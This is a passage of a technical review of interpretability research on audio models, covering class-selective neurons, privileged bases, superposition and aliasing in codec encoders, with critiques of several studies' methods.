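Some neurons respond to the same feature in more than one dataset. In the self-supervised model, the neurons for women's voices in VoxCeleb1 overlap mainly with those for women's voices in CREMA-D, and the same is true for men's voices. The supervised model shows almost no such overlap. In both models, the neurons for a given octave also overlap between two sets of notes made with different kinds of synthesis, most strongly for the lowest and highest octaves.

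Some of the "gender" neurons in M2D may respond to the pitch of a voice, since women's voices are higher on average. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons associated with phonemes, gender and pitch in a variant of HuBERT, and found considerable overlap between those for gender and those for pitch. Comparing M2D's "gender" neurons with the octave neurons would help test this explanation.

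Everyday sounds carry over less well. Laughter shares a fair number of neurons with itself across the two datasets, as do flushing toilets. But the neurons for "cough" in one dataset overlap more with those for "dog" in the other than with those for "coughing", and the neurons for "train" overlap more with those for "wind" than with those for "train". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that some coughs sound like barks and that many train recordings have wind in the background. If so, the neurons group clips by what is audible in them, regardless of the source, and the groups match human categories only when members of a category sound alike. The train result is also partly a labelling problem, because a clip that contains both a train and wind has only one label.

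Classes within a single dataset also share neurons. Classical music and jazz share many, as do angry and happy speech, which are both energetic. German and English share neurons, and so do Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Kawamura and colleagues link these language groups to vowel reduction, the weakening of vowels in unstressed syllables, which is more common in Germanic languages than in Romance ones. Russian, a Slavic language, doesn't fit this explanation because it has strong vowel reduction. Differences in speakers or recording conditions between the languages could also produce these groups.

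### What the counts can show

The second filter always selects the lowest 1% or 2% of neurons, so it would select some in any network, even one with random weights. For M2D, 1% of 36,864 neurons is about 369, and shuffling the labels would leave that number about the same.

The size of that pool also limits how specific the neurons can be. VoxForge has six languages with an average of 199.2 neurons each, or about 1,195 assignments in total. At most 369 different neurons share these assignments, so each neuron belongs to at least three of the six languages on average. By contrast, when Tang and colleagues applied their score to a large text model, they found about 23,000 language-specific neurons with about 34,500 assignments among seven languages, or about 1.5 languages per neuron.

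A higher number of neurons per class is therefore not evidence of greater selectivity, because the number can rise when more neurons pass the third filter or when each neuron counts for more classes. Sharing neurons between classes can also raise coverage but doesn't guarantee that it will be high, since the supervised model's coverage on VoxCeleb1 was 49%.

Kawamura and colleagues compared the self-supervised model with the supervised one, but did not use an untrained network or shuffled labels as controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several common interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. An untrained network might well have neurons that prefer certain octaves, because its input is already arranged by frequency. Shuffling the labels would show how much selectivity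 arises by chance in small classes, such as those in VoxCeleb1, where 1,500 clips cover 35 nationalities, or about 43 clips each.

The overlaps between datasets are harder to explain by the selection filters, because the filters don't require the neurons for women's voices in one dataset to match those in another. Comparison with an untrained network would still be useful, especially for octaves.

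### Removing the neurons

Kawamura and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect classification by setting their outputs to zero. They first removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz. The model had classified both genres perfectly, and removing these neurons reportedly improved its accuracy on country and pop. Removing 26 random neurons changed nothing. So the shared neurons influence the classifier, but this experiment doesn't show that the classifier needs them to recognise classical music or jazz.

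The emotion experiment gives clearer evidence. Removing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly, while removing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

Random neurons are a weak control, however, because many of them may rarely be active. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested several ways of choosing neurons in three models that take in speech and answer in text. In one of them, Audio Flamingo 3, removing the 0.5% of neurons most often active for an emotion cut accuracy by about 35 percentage points, both on that emotion and on the others. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. A fair control for the entropy score would use neurons that are equally active but not selective.

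Zhao and colleagues also tested the entropy score, which mostly failed to find neurons specific to an emotion. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the neurons chosen for one emotion. The margin score is a neuron's activation probability for its top emotion minus its activation probability for the runner-up.

| Model | Entropy: same emotion | Entropy: other emotions | Margin: same emotion | Margin: other emotions |
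|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.0 | 0.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.8 | −0.9 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −14.6 | +0.7 |

These models evidently contain neurons with emotion-specific effects, but the entropy score is a poor way to find them. This doesn't refute the results for M2D, which is a different kind of network. Zhao and colleagues studied the part of each model that produces text, where a neuron may be tied more closely to the answer "angry" than to an angry voice.

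Lin and colleagues found similarly specific effects for gender in a version of their model trained to identify speakers. They counted a neuron as active in a frame if its absolute activation was in the top 1%, and selected neurons that were active for at least 80% of phonemes when spoken by one gender but not by the other. Erasing the contribution of the "male" neurons raised the error rate by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. Erasing the contribution of the "female" neurons raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. These experiments all remove neurons in groups, so they don't show that any one neuron carries a property by itself.

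### More specific or more polysemantic?

*AND* concludes that self-supervised training makes neurons more polysemantic, while Kawamura and colleagues conclude that it produces more class-specific neurons. The two papers measure different things, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

*AND* examines each output unit of every linear layer and checks whether the captions of the five clips that activate it most have something in common. One network has more than 55,000 of these units, many of them in layers without a privileged basis. Kawamura and colleagues examine only neurons inside the feed-forward layers, select a small fraction with low entropy, and count any activation above zero as a response, regardless of its strength. A network could easily have a few hundred neurons that favour certain classes and tens of thousands that respond to a mixture.

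The results may agree. If M2D's selected neurons each belong to several classes, as they must for VoxForge, they are polysemantic with respect to those labels. But each neuron may still respond to a single quality that its classes share. For example, a neuron active for both coughs and barks responds to two things if sounds are grouped by their cause, but perhaps to only one, such as short, rough bursts, if they are grouped by how they sound. Testing the neuron on new short, rough sounds that come from neither people nor dogs would help show which description fits better.

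## Why do a network's coordinates often fail to match human concepts?

Neurons that respond to several different things are also common in text and image networks, and the main explanations aren't specific to audio. In some layers, the choice of coordinates makes no difference to what the network computes, so there is no reason for individual coordinates to match human concepts. In other layers, the network may have more properties to represent than it has coordinates. Training also rewards whatever helps a network predict its target, which may be something people have no word for.

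### Rotating a layer without changing its output

Take two layers with no nonlinear function between them, which turn an input x into activations W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x. As noted earlier, rotating the coordinates and reversing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the output unchanged. With a rotation R:

(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) conclude that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature.

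The loss depends only on the network's output, so training doesn't favour one set of coordinates over a rotated set that gives the same output. Adding the common penalty on the sum of the squared weights doesn't change this, because a rotation leaves that sum unchanged. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, hardly any of the possible rotations put concepts on the axes, so concepts are very unlikely to line up with them by chance.

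A function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees first, as in the example of pitch and loudness, changes the values to (0, 1.41). ReLU doesn't change these, so turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No later set of weights can undo the rotation for every input.

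Reordering the neurons still makes no difference if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. So the nonlinearity singles out a set of axes, and a network may benefit from placing features along them, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

### Do trained networks prefer particular axes?

Brown and colleagues tested whether a network with nonlinearities works equally well with any choice of axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when they froze the same layers with random weights. Retraining the later layers could not make up for the rotation, so the network's accuracy depended on its original axes.

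Brown and colleagues also tested whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes. They paired each neuron in one network with a neuron in another, choosing the pairing with the best overall agreement. This agreement stayed almost constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, pairs from trained networks agreed less than pairs from untrained ones. Many different sets of axes therefore seem to work about equally well. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had already found that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular axes within them. When Brown and colleagues copied two early blocks from one network into another and froze them, the later neurons matched much better.

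Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report more agreement in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brain systems for the same sense. This may not conflict with the result from Brown and colleagues, who used untrained networks as their baseline. A test for special axes can instead compare a trained network's axes with random rotations of the same activations. Axes could easily score well above that baseline even if many neurons had no close partner in another network.

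*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which two networks must share axes. It assumes that a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's, both at some layer and at the next. ReLU puts a sharp bend in the output wherever a coordinate crosses zero, and no linear map can straighten it. The bends in the two networks must therefore coincide, and so must the axes. If the task requires a layer to use at least m of its d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of the axes must match.

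That guarantee is weak for wide layers. If a task requires only 200 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, the theorem covers a fifth of the axes, which may help explain why wide networks agreed so little. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the last layer implies agreement at earlier ones, but only for networks without redundant neurons, which trained networks often have. In transformers, which Whisper and most of the other speech models in this report use, the result about axes applies to the feed-forward and attention parts but not to the residual stream.

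*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tests whether a single network's activations align with the directions that its activation function singles out. The method takes two of these directions, which together define a plane, and sweeps a narrow cone around that plane like the beam of a spotlight. At each angle, it measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone. The activations cluster around the special directions if this share peaks whenever the cone points along one of them, but not if it stays flat.

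Bird then designed activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons' axes. One small image network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. After training, its activations clustered around some of the new directions and did not align preferentially with the neurons' axes. A follow-up study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compares two versions of the tanh function. The ordinary version squashes each coordinate separately, while the other squashes only the vector's length and so treats all directions alike. Activations formed separate clusters with the ordinary version but stayed spread out with the other.

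These experiments give good evidence that the activation function can cause alignment, at least in small networks that compress and rebuild images. They also weaken the idea that alignment must reflect clear-cut categories in the world, because some of it comes from the choice of function.

### Special axes without special meanings

The residual stream is a useful test of the symmetry argument because, apart from a normalising step, only linear maps read from it and write to it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) made that step independent of the axes in a text model with 200 million parameters, then rotated the whole stream. The loss barely changed, as the argument implies.

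The trained model's coordinates were nevertheless unusual. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The team measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Features in random directions should spread over many coordinates and give a kurtosis of about 3, but the model's was far higher. When the team trained models with fixed random rotations built in, the kurtosis of the stream fell to 3 and performance stayed the same.

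The team suspected the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this with a text model of 12 million parameters, in which the special coordinates disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

An axis can therefore stand out for reasons unrelated to the input. This might also explain the odd coordinates Sadov found in Whisper's residual stream, although nobody seems to have repeated the Adam experiment on a speech model.

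### More features than dimensions

Turning the axes can solve the mismatch only if there are enough of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, using a model small enough to work through by hand. The input x lists how strongly each feature is present. A matrix W squeezes it into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and the model then tries to recover the list:

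x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose there are three features, a bark, a bell and a cough, and h has only two dimensions. Let each feature have a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- bark: (1, 0)
- bell: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cough: (−0.5, −0.87)

The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two. With b set to zero, the model gives the following results.

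| Sounds present | x | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bark and bell | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single sound is reconstructed perfectly, because the interference with the other two features is negative and ReLU removes it. Two sounds together are reconstructed at half strength. Three cancel out, so the layer represents them the same way as silence.

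Sharing two dimensions among three sounds works better when the sounds rarely coincide. If each sound is present with probability p, independently of the others, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two sounds a dimension each and always output the average value p for the third, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the smaller error when p is below 1/3. If each sound is present 1% of the time, the average error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 with a sound dropped, about 65 times as much. If each is present half the time, the error is 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 with a sound dropped.

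Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a two-dimensional version of the model on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the model stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without ReLU, storing more than two features never reduced the model's error, however rare the features were.

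In the example with three sounds, the first coordinate of h goes up for a bark and down for a bell or a cough. No rotation can fix this, because there are three directions and only two axes. Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, only a limited number of features can be active at once, because each adds a little interference to the others.

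Noise during training is another possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bereska and Gavves give the example of randomly switching neurons off, which can spread one feature over several neurons so that the feature is not lost when one of them is off.

### Is sound too dense for superposition?

When someone sings in a church, a single frame of the recording has a pitch, a loudness, a vowel, a singer and an echo. If each of these is a feature, many features are active in almost every frame. Superposition should then cause more interference in audio than in text, and methods that rebuild activations from a few directions should work less well. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

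Paek and colleagues call audio "inherently dense" to explain why it needs compressing before a model can handle it, but they don't measure how dense it is. A recording can contain many numbers per second without having many active features.

Whether features are dense also depends on how one counts them. Every sung frame has a pitch, but few have a pitch near middle C, just as few frames of speech contain an "m". A network could represent pitch with one dense direction that is active in nearly every frame, or with dozens of sparse directions that are each active occasionally.

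Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that one frame of speech can carry many properties at once. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, they took the frame at the centre of each speech sound and looked for properties of that sound and its neighbours. To find a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, they averaged the frames in which the current sound was voiced and subtracted the average of those in which it was not. They repeated this for the two sounds before and the two after, and for seven other properties such as nasality, which gave 40 directions.

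Directions for different positions were nearly perpendicular, so the model can represent "this sound is voiced" separately from "the last sound was voiced". The directions were shorter for more distant sounds. Adding and subtracting activation vectors, as in "b" minus "d" plus "t" to get "p", worked for the current sound and its immediate neighbours but hardly at all for sounds two places away.

Speech always carries information about both the speaker and the sounds being spoken, and these too seem to have separate directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, averaged a model's activations for each speaker and, separately, for each speech sound, then found the directions along which the averages varied most. Across the top 20 speaker directions, the average similarity to the closest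 speech-sound direction was 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular. This is less striking than it sounds, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space would score about 0.1 on the same comparison.

In a better test, Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions. The error rate of a speaker probe rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while that of a speech-sound probe rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) extended the analysis to more models. It supports the idea that separating speaker directions from speech-sound directions makes speech sounds easier to extract, but suggests that spreading the speech sounds evenly across their own directions may matter more.

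The toy model predicts this kind of separation. Elhage and colleagues gave it only ten dimensions and trained it on two groups of ten features, where the features within a group always appeared together. The model learned perpendicular directions within each group, so the interference was between features from different groups. A speech model could similarly keep the properties of a voice separate from one another while letting them overlap with properties of, say, engines. Forty directions take up little of a layer with around a thousand dimensions, so even if a frame has many properties, the layer could still store rarer ones in superposition. None of these speech studies tested for that overlap.

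The evidence on sparse methods is harder to interpret. Paek and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three kinds of audio latents, using the same range of settings for each. The share of inactive features was 55% to 95% for EnCodec, 65% to 98% for the music generator DiffRhythm, and 99.3% to 99.9% for WavTokenizer, another codec. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 95% would leave about 820 active at once and 99.9% about 16. These differences suggest that density doesn't depend on sound alone. But a sparsity penalty also affects latents of different sizes differently, so the percentages don't measure density cleanly. Linear probes for pitch were about equally accurate at every level of sparsity, which is evidence against the prediction that forcing sparsity loses such properties.

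Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT and had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept. They treat this as a sign of good separation, but it also means that the concepts they tested were spread across more than one or two directions.

Properties that tend to occur together can also be hard to separate, even when few are active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which two features were active on average, but allowed the autoencoders only 1.8 active directions on average. The learned directions mixed features when they were correlated, but not when the correlation was zero. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found similar mixing when the autoencoder had too few directions in total, because approximating several features reduced the error more than reconstructing one exactly. An autoencoder with enough directions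 recovered the true features despite the correlation. Real sound has many such correlations, for example between a speaker's sex and the pitch of their voice.

None of this work compares audio with text under matched conditions. A fair test would train the same sparse autoencoder on text and audio models of equal width, then count the active features each needs to reach the same reconstruction accuracy. Even this test would not show that the recovered directions are correct, because data may not be enough to identify a correct basis.

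### What training rewards

Even if each neuron represented one feature, without superposition, those features could be hard to put into words. In the earlier two-number example, the rotated layer's first coordinate mixed pitch and loudness. People tend to raise both when they shout, so the mixture might be more useful for detecting shouting than either property alone.

The training task affects what a representation emphasises, as in the models Liu and colleagues studied. The main one learned to pick out the true upcoming frame from decoys spoken by the same person, so knowing the speaker was little help. The test data had 40 speakers and 39 speech sounds, yet of the 13 directions with the most variation, ten matched speech sounds only, two matched both, and one matched speakers only. The strongest direction had vowels at one end and sounds such as "s" at the other, a scale that phoneticians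 call sonority but few listeners would think to name.

Masked prediction, the task that HuBERT learns from, may lead a model to learn even less familiar properties. The surrounding sounds help a model predict a hidden stretch of speech, and speakers blend neighbouring sounds together. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is why a frame carries information about its neighbours. A direction for "the next sound is voiced" would be useful to such a model, but someone listening to that frame would have no reason to describe it that way.

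Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Bereska and Gavves cite work that interprets this as reliance on patterns that are useful to the network but meaningless to people. Even if networks shared the same axes, those axes might still not match human concepts, because the theorem about hard tasks implies only that networks will agree with one another. Codecs learn from a different target, the sound itself, and their encoders mix frequencies from the first layer.

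## What does the design of audio encoders do to pitch and timbre?

Encoders that take in raw waveforms may have a problem beyond those that affect many kinds of network, because they shorten the signal in a way that makes different frequencies look alike. Cosme-Clifford (2026), in *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models*, argues that this design prevents access to the individual frequencies behind pitch and timbre, whatever the encoder learns. The paper shows that EnCodec, the Descript Audio Codec (DAC) and the encoder of the music generator Stable Audio mix frequencies together, but other studies suggest that much of the information survives.

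### Strided convolution and aliasing

A convolutional layer slides a short filter along a signal and, at each position, outputs a weighted sum of the samples under the filter. If the filter moves one sample at a time, the output is as long as the input. With a stride of 4, it moves four samples at a time and outputs a quarter as many values. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own channel of output.

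An encoder's total downsampling factor is the product of its strides. The version of EnCodec that Cosme-Clifford tested takes in 48,000 samples a second and has strides of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so it outputs one latent vector for every 320 samples, or 150 a second. DAC outputs 86.13 vectors a second, and Stable Audio's encoder outputs 21.53.

A channel with 150 values a second can't represent every frequency faithfully. Between one value and the next, a 50 Hz tone completes a third of a cycle and a 200 Hz tone completes one and a third. The values don't capture the extra whole cycle, so the two tones can produce the same series. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn too slowly or backwards. Adding a multiple of 150 Hz to a tone's frequency doesn't change its alias, so the alias is f mod 150, the remainder when the frequency f is divided by 150.

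Before dropping samples, engineers usually prevent aliasing with a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above half the new sampling rate. None of the three encoders includes one. In EnCodec, such a filter would remove everything above 75 Hz, which is most of the content of speech and music. An encoder with so few values per second therefore has to let higher frequencies alias or first convert them into something that changes more slowly, such as the energy in each frequency band.

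### Counting collisions

A sung or played note consists mostly of harmonics, tones at whole-number multiples of a fundamental frequency. Their spacing largely determines the pitch, and their relative strengths contribute to the timbre. The table lists the aliases of the first six harmonics of a 200 Hz note.

| Harmonic | Frequency (Hz) | Alias in EnCodec (f mod 150) | Alias in DAC (f mod 86.13) |
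|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 55.5 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 800 | 50 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | 80.3 |

In EnCodec, the six harmonics have only three aliases between them. Cosme-Clifford puts frequencies with the same alias into one class and argues that an encoder can represent at most one component from each class. The collapse rate is the share of components that this rules out. With n components in q classes, it is:

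(n − q) / n = (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5

This rule is lenient for a single channel, which can't distinguish 100 Hz from 50 Hz. Moving two-thirds of a cycle forwards between one value and the next looks the same as moving a third of a cycle backwards.

How soon the aliases repeat depends heavily on the note. For a 200 Hz note, 200/150 reduces to 4/3, so the aliases repeat after three harmonics. For the A that orchestras tune to, at 440 Hz, 440/150 reduces to 44/15, so they repeat only after 15. The first six harmonics of that A have aliases at 140, 130, 120, 110, 100 and 90 Hz, so none of them collide.

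To test the rule, Cosme-Clifford generated 643 mixtures of 3 to 20 pure tones, passed them through each encoder and looked for peaks in the spectrum of each latent channel. The rule predicted average collapse rates of 28% to 31%, and the observed rates were 31% to 35%. For every encoder, the predicted and observed rates correlated at about 0.99 across the mixtures.

The averages are weak evidence about ordinary music. By the paper's recipe, 343 of the 643 mixtures have a fundamental that is a simple fraction of the encoder's latent rate, which is the condition for exact collisions. Real notes also waver in pitch, and many instruments have harmonics that are slightly out of tune with one another.

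### Does a collision destroy information?

An encoder applies the same weights at every position, so a steady 200 Hz note can produce peaks only at the note's aliases, whatever the weights are. Even an encoder that preserved the sound perfectly would have peaks in the same places. The high correlation therefore follows from aliasing and does not show that the encoder has lost anything.

Two channels are enough to show how colliding tones can remain distinguishable. Suppose that channel A reads the waveform 150 times a second, and channel B does the same but always 2.5 milliseconds later. The sound contains a 200 Hz tone and an 800 Hz tone, which contribute a and b to channel A at some moment. In 2.5 milliseconds the 200 Hz tone completes half a cycle, so its contribution changes sign. The 800 Hz tone completes exactly two cycles, so its contribution stays the same:

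- A = a + b
- B = −a + b

Weighted sums of the two channels recover the tones: (A − B) / 2 gives a, and (A + B) / 2 gives b. Each channel on its own oscillates at 50 Hz and appears to have merged them. Weighted sums also recover pitch and loudness in the rotated layer, where neither number shows them alone.

An encoder could even cut the waveform into blocks of 320 samples and use each block as a vector. This would lose no information, although each of its 320 channels would alias as badly as EnCodec's. Vaidyanathan's *A Tutorial on Multirate Digital Filter Banks* reviews classical signal-processing systems that rely on the same principle. They split a signal into bands and keep only as many samples in total as the original had. Each band aliases, but the right filters can rebuild the signal perfectly because the aliasing in neighbouring bands cancels out. The limit of one component per class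 therefore applies to a single channel, not to a whole latent vector.

wav2vec 2.0 also begins with strided convolutions on the raw waveform, and outputs about 50 vectors a second. In *Opening the Black Box of Wav2vec Feature Encoder*, Choi and Yeo (2022) played the trained encoder pure tones at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 Hz. Its vectors for the five tones were very different, with cosine similarities between −0.23 and 0.37, even though all five are multiples of 50 Hz and so have the same alias. By Cosme-Clifford's rule, the encoder shouldn't have been able to distinguish them.

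Mixtures are a harder test than separate tones. Choi and Yeo also combined a 100 Hz tone with a 700 Hz tone, which again have the same alias, and varied the strength of each. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, the mixtures formed a grid, with each tone's strength changing along a different side. Such plots can distort distances, so a probe for each tone's strength would be better evidence. Still, the grid would be hard to explain if the encoder had merged the two tones.

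Image networks give similar results. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) trained a network to tell apart patterns that oscillate at 400 combinations of frequencies. It was right 99.2% of the time, even though more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled layers had aliased. On noisier patterns, accuracy improved with more channels but not with more layers. They suggest that redundancy between channels lets later layers recover the frequencies. They also mention an earlier experiment in which a network failed at a comparable task with one-dimensional signals, possibly because it had too few filters.

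DAC's encoder can hold a lot of such redundancy. It has 1,024 channels, so it produces about 88,200 numbers a second from 44,100 samples, although the quantiser then reduces them to a much more compact code. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) lists only 128 channels for the 48 kHz version of EnCodec, whose encoder therefore produces 19,200 numbers a second from 96,000 samples (48,000 in each stereo channel). It may well have to discard something, but the strides alone don't determine what.

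### How narrow are the filters?

In DAC, the harmonics of the 200 Hz note do not collide exactly, but the aliases of the first and fourth are only about 3 Hz apart. Cosme-Clifford argues that an encoder cannot separate such close aliases if its filters are wider than the gap between them. To measure the filters, Cosme-Clifford plays pure tones to each encoder and records how strongly each channel responds to each frequency. The narrowest clear peak in DAC is 8.30 Hz wide.

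A filter that covers a longer stretch of sound can respond to a narrower band of frequencies. Two tones 1 Hz apart take one second to drift out of step and back, so a filter that covers T seconds can separate frequencies down to a spacing of about 1/T Hz. Cosme-Clifford reports that the best filters are 10 to 35 times wider than this limit, and concludes that the encoders use their capacity poorly.

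Those ratios appear far too high. For DAC, a ratio of 35 implies a limit of 0.24 Hz, which would require a filter covering more than four seconds. For Stable Audio, the implied limit would require a filter covering about 21 seconds, but the test tones lasted only two. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix imply that each DAC latent depends on about 0.18 seconds of sound, which gives a limit of 5.5 Hz. The table compares the limits and gives the widths after the paper's proposed remedy, all in hertz.

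| Encoder | Narrowest filter | Limit implied by the paper's ratio | Limit from the layer sizes | Narrowest filter after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 14.16 | 1.4 | 17.7 | 6.93 |
| DAC | 8.30 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 4.64 |
| Stable Audio | 1.47 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.12 |

By this calculation, the narrowest filters in DAC and Stable Audio are close to the limit. EnCodec's is narrower than its convolutions alone would allow, probably because it also has a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier frames. So the main constraint is the short stretch of sound that each encoder covers. Cosme-Clifford also found that an estimate based only on the layers' shapes predicted the narrowest filter to within 2 Hz in all three encoders, which fits this explanation.

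The test tones also covered only the range from 1 Hz to half the latent rate, which is 43 Hz for DAC and about 11 Hz for Stable Audio. Most musical notes are higher. A channel that responds to a 28 Hz tone need not respond the same way to a 200 Hz tone, even though the two alias to nearly the same frequency, because the early layers process them before most of the downsampling. Repeating the measurement with tones at 200 and 800 Hz would show whether DAC's channels can distinguish them.

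### Gabor Latent Refactorization

Cosme-Clifford's remedy, Gabor Latent Refactorization, works on an already trained encoder. It passes each latent channel through a fixed bank of Gabor filters, which are short bursts of a sine wave. Each filter responds when the channel oscillates at a particular rate, and for DAC the rates run from 1 to 45 Hz. A linear regression, fitted on 1,000 synthetic notes, then rebuilds each original channel from the filters' outputs. The rebuilt latents had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals, so the existing decoder could turn them back into sound.

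The method describes how each channel changes over time, much as a spectrogram does for a waveform, rather than finding a new basis for a single latent vector. DAC's Gabor filters span 41 frames, or nearly half a second, more than twice the stretch of sound that one latent depends on. Much of the improvement in resolution may come simply from this longer stretch, which also makes timing less precise. The paper reports that the method brings the filters to within 1.5 to 3 times the limit, but that limit is the Gabor filters' own, so the ratios from before and after the change are not comparable. In hertz, the narrowest filter becomes about half as wide in EnCodec and DAC, but wider in Stable Audio.

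In the main test of control, Cosme-Clifford replaced one note in a three-note chord, encoded 200 such pairs of chords with DAC, and compared their energies. A trial succeeded if energy fell at the old note's alias and rose at the new note's. All 200 trials succeeded with the Gabor filters. Only 60 succeeded with the original latents, for which Cosme-Clifford used the five channels that responded most to each note on its own.

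This test is easier than it sounds. Both chords go through the encoder in the normal way, so no latent is edited. The paper also left out chords in which another note's alias fell near either of the two being compared. If a tone disappears and nothing else has a similar alias, its energy is very likely to drop. The comparison with the original latents is also weak, because it uses the average energy of a few channels and ignores how channels vary relative to one another, which is what separated the tones in the two-channel example. A linear probe on all 1,024 channels would be a fairer baseline. A trial succeeds only if two changes both go in the right direction, which independent random changes would produce 25% of the time, not the 50% that Cosme-Clifford treats as chance. The original latents' 30% is therefore close to chance and not evidence of active interference.

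Replacing the same note in different chords changed the Gabor energies in similar ways, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 across chords, compared with 0.61 for changes in the original channels' energies. The Gabor description therefore seems to depend less on which other notes are playing.

Cosme-Clifford also tested 1,037 pairs of real string notes by encoding both notes with DAC, moving in steps from one set of latents to the other, and decoding each step. In 97.3% of pairs, energy at the first note's fundamental was lower at the end than at the start, while energy at the second note's fundamental was higher. But the start and end are just the two recordings after ordinary compression, so the result shows only that DAC can reproduce two different notes, and it would be the same without the Gabor filters. Testing the method itself would require changing the Gabor outputs for one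 note, rebuilding the latents, decoding them, and checking that the other notes stayed the same.

### Pitch and timbre in trained codecs

A codec's decoder works only from the latents, so any pitch information in the decoder must have passed through the encoder. McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, probed the decoder of a 32 kHz version of EnCodec made for music. Linear probes predicted the pitch of pure tones with an R² of 0.99, but the average for recordings of strings and singing was only 0.44.

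The drop might mean that pitch becomes entangled with other properties in real sound, as Cosme-Clifford would expect. However, the string recordings include ensembles, for which a single pitch label is at best partly right, and each probe had only 500 examples. Brightness was easier to predict from natural recordings, with an R² of 0.83, so the encoder preserves at least one aspect of timbre well.

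Paek and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained linear probes on sparse features of the latents from EnCodec, WavTokenizer and an encoder shared by Stable Audio and DiffRhythm. The probes identified the correct note out of 66 in 75% to 87% of cases, but the correct brightness level out of 20 in only 17% to 46%. The scoring may explain much of the difference, since a guess one level too bright counts as wrong here but barely reduces R². The pitch result makes a serious loss of pitch in these encoders unlikely. Cosme-Clifford notes that interpretability studies have rarely recovered individual frequencies from such models, but researchers have found features for timbre and instruments in MusicGen, which works with codec tokens.

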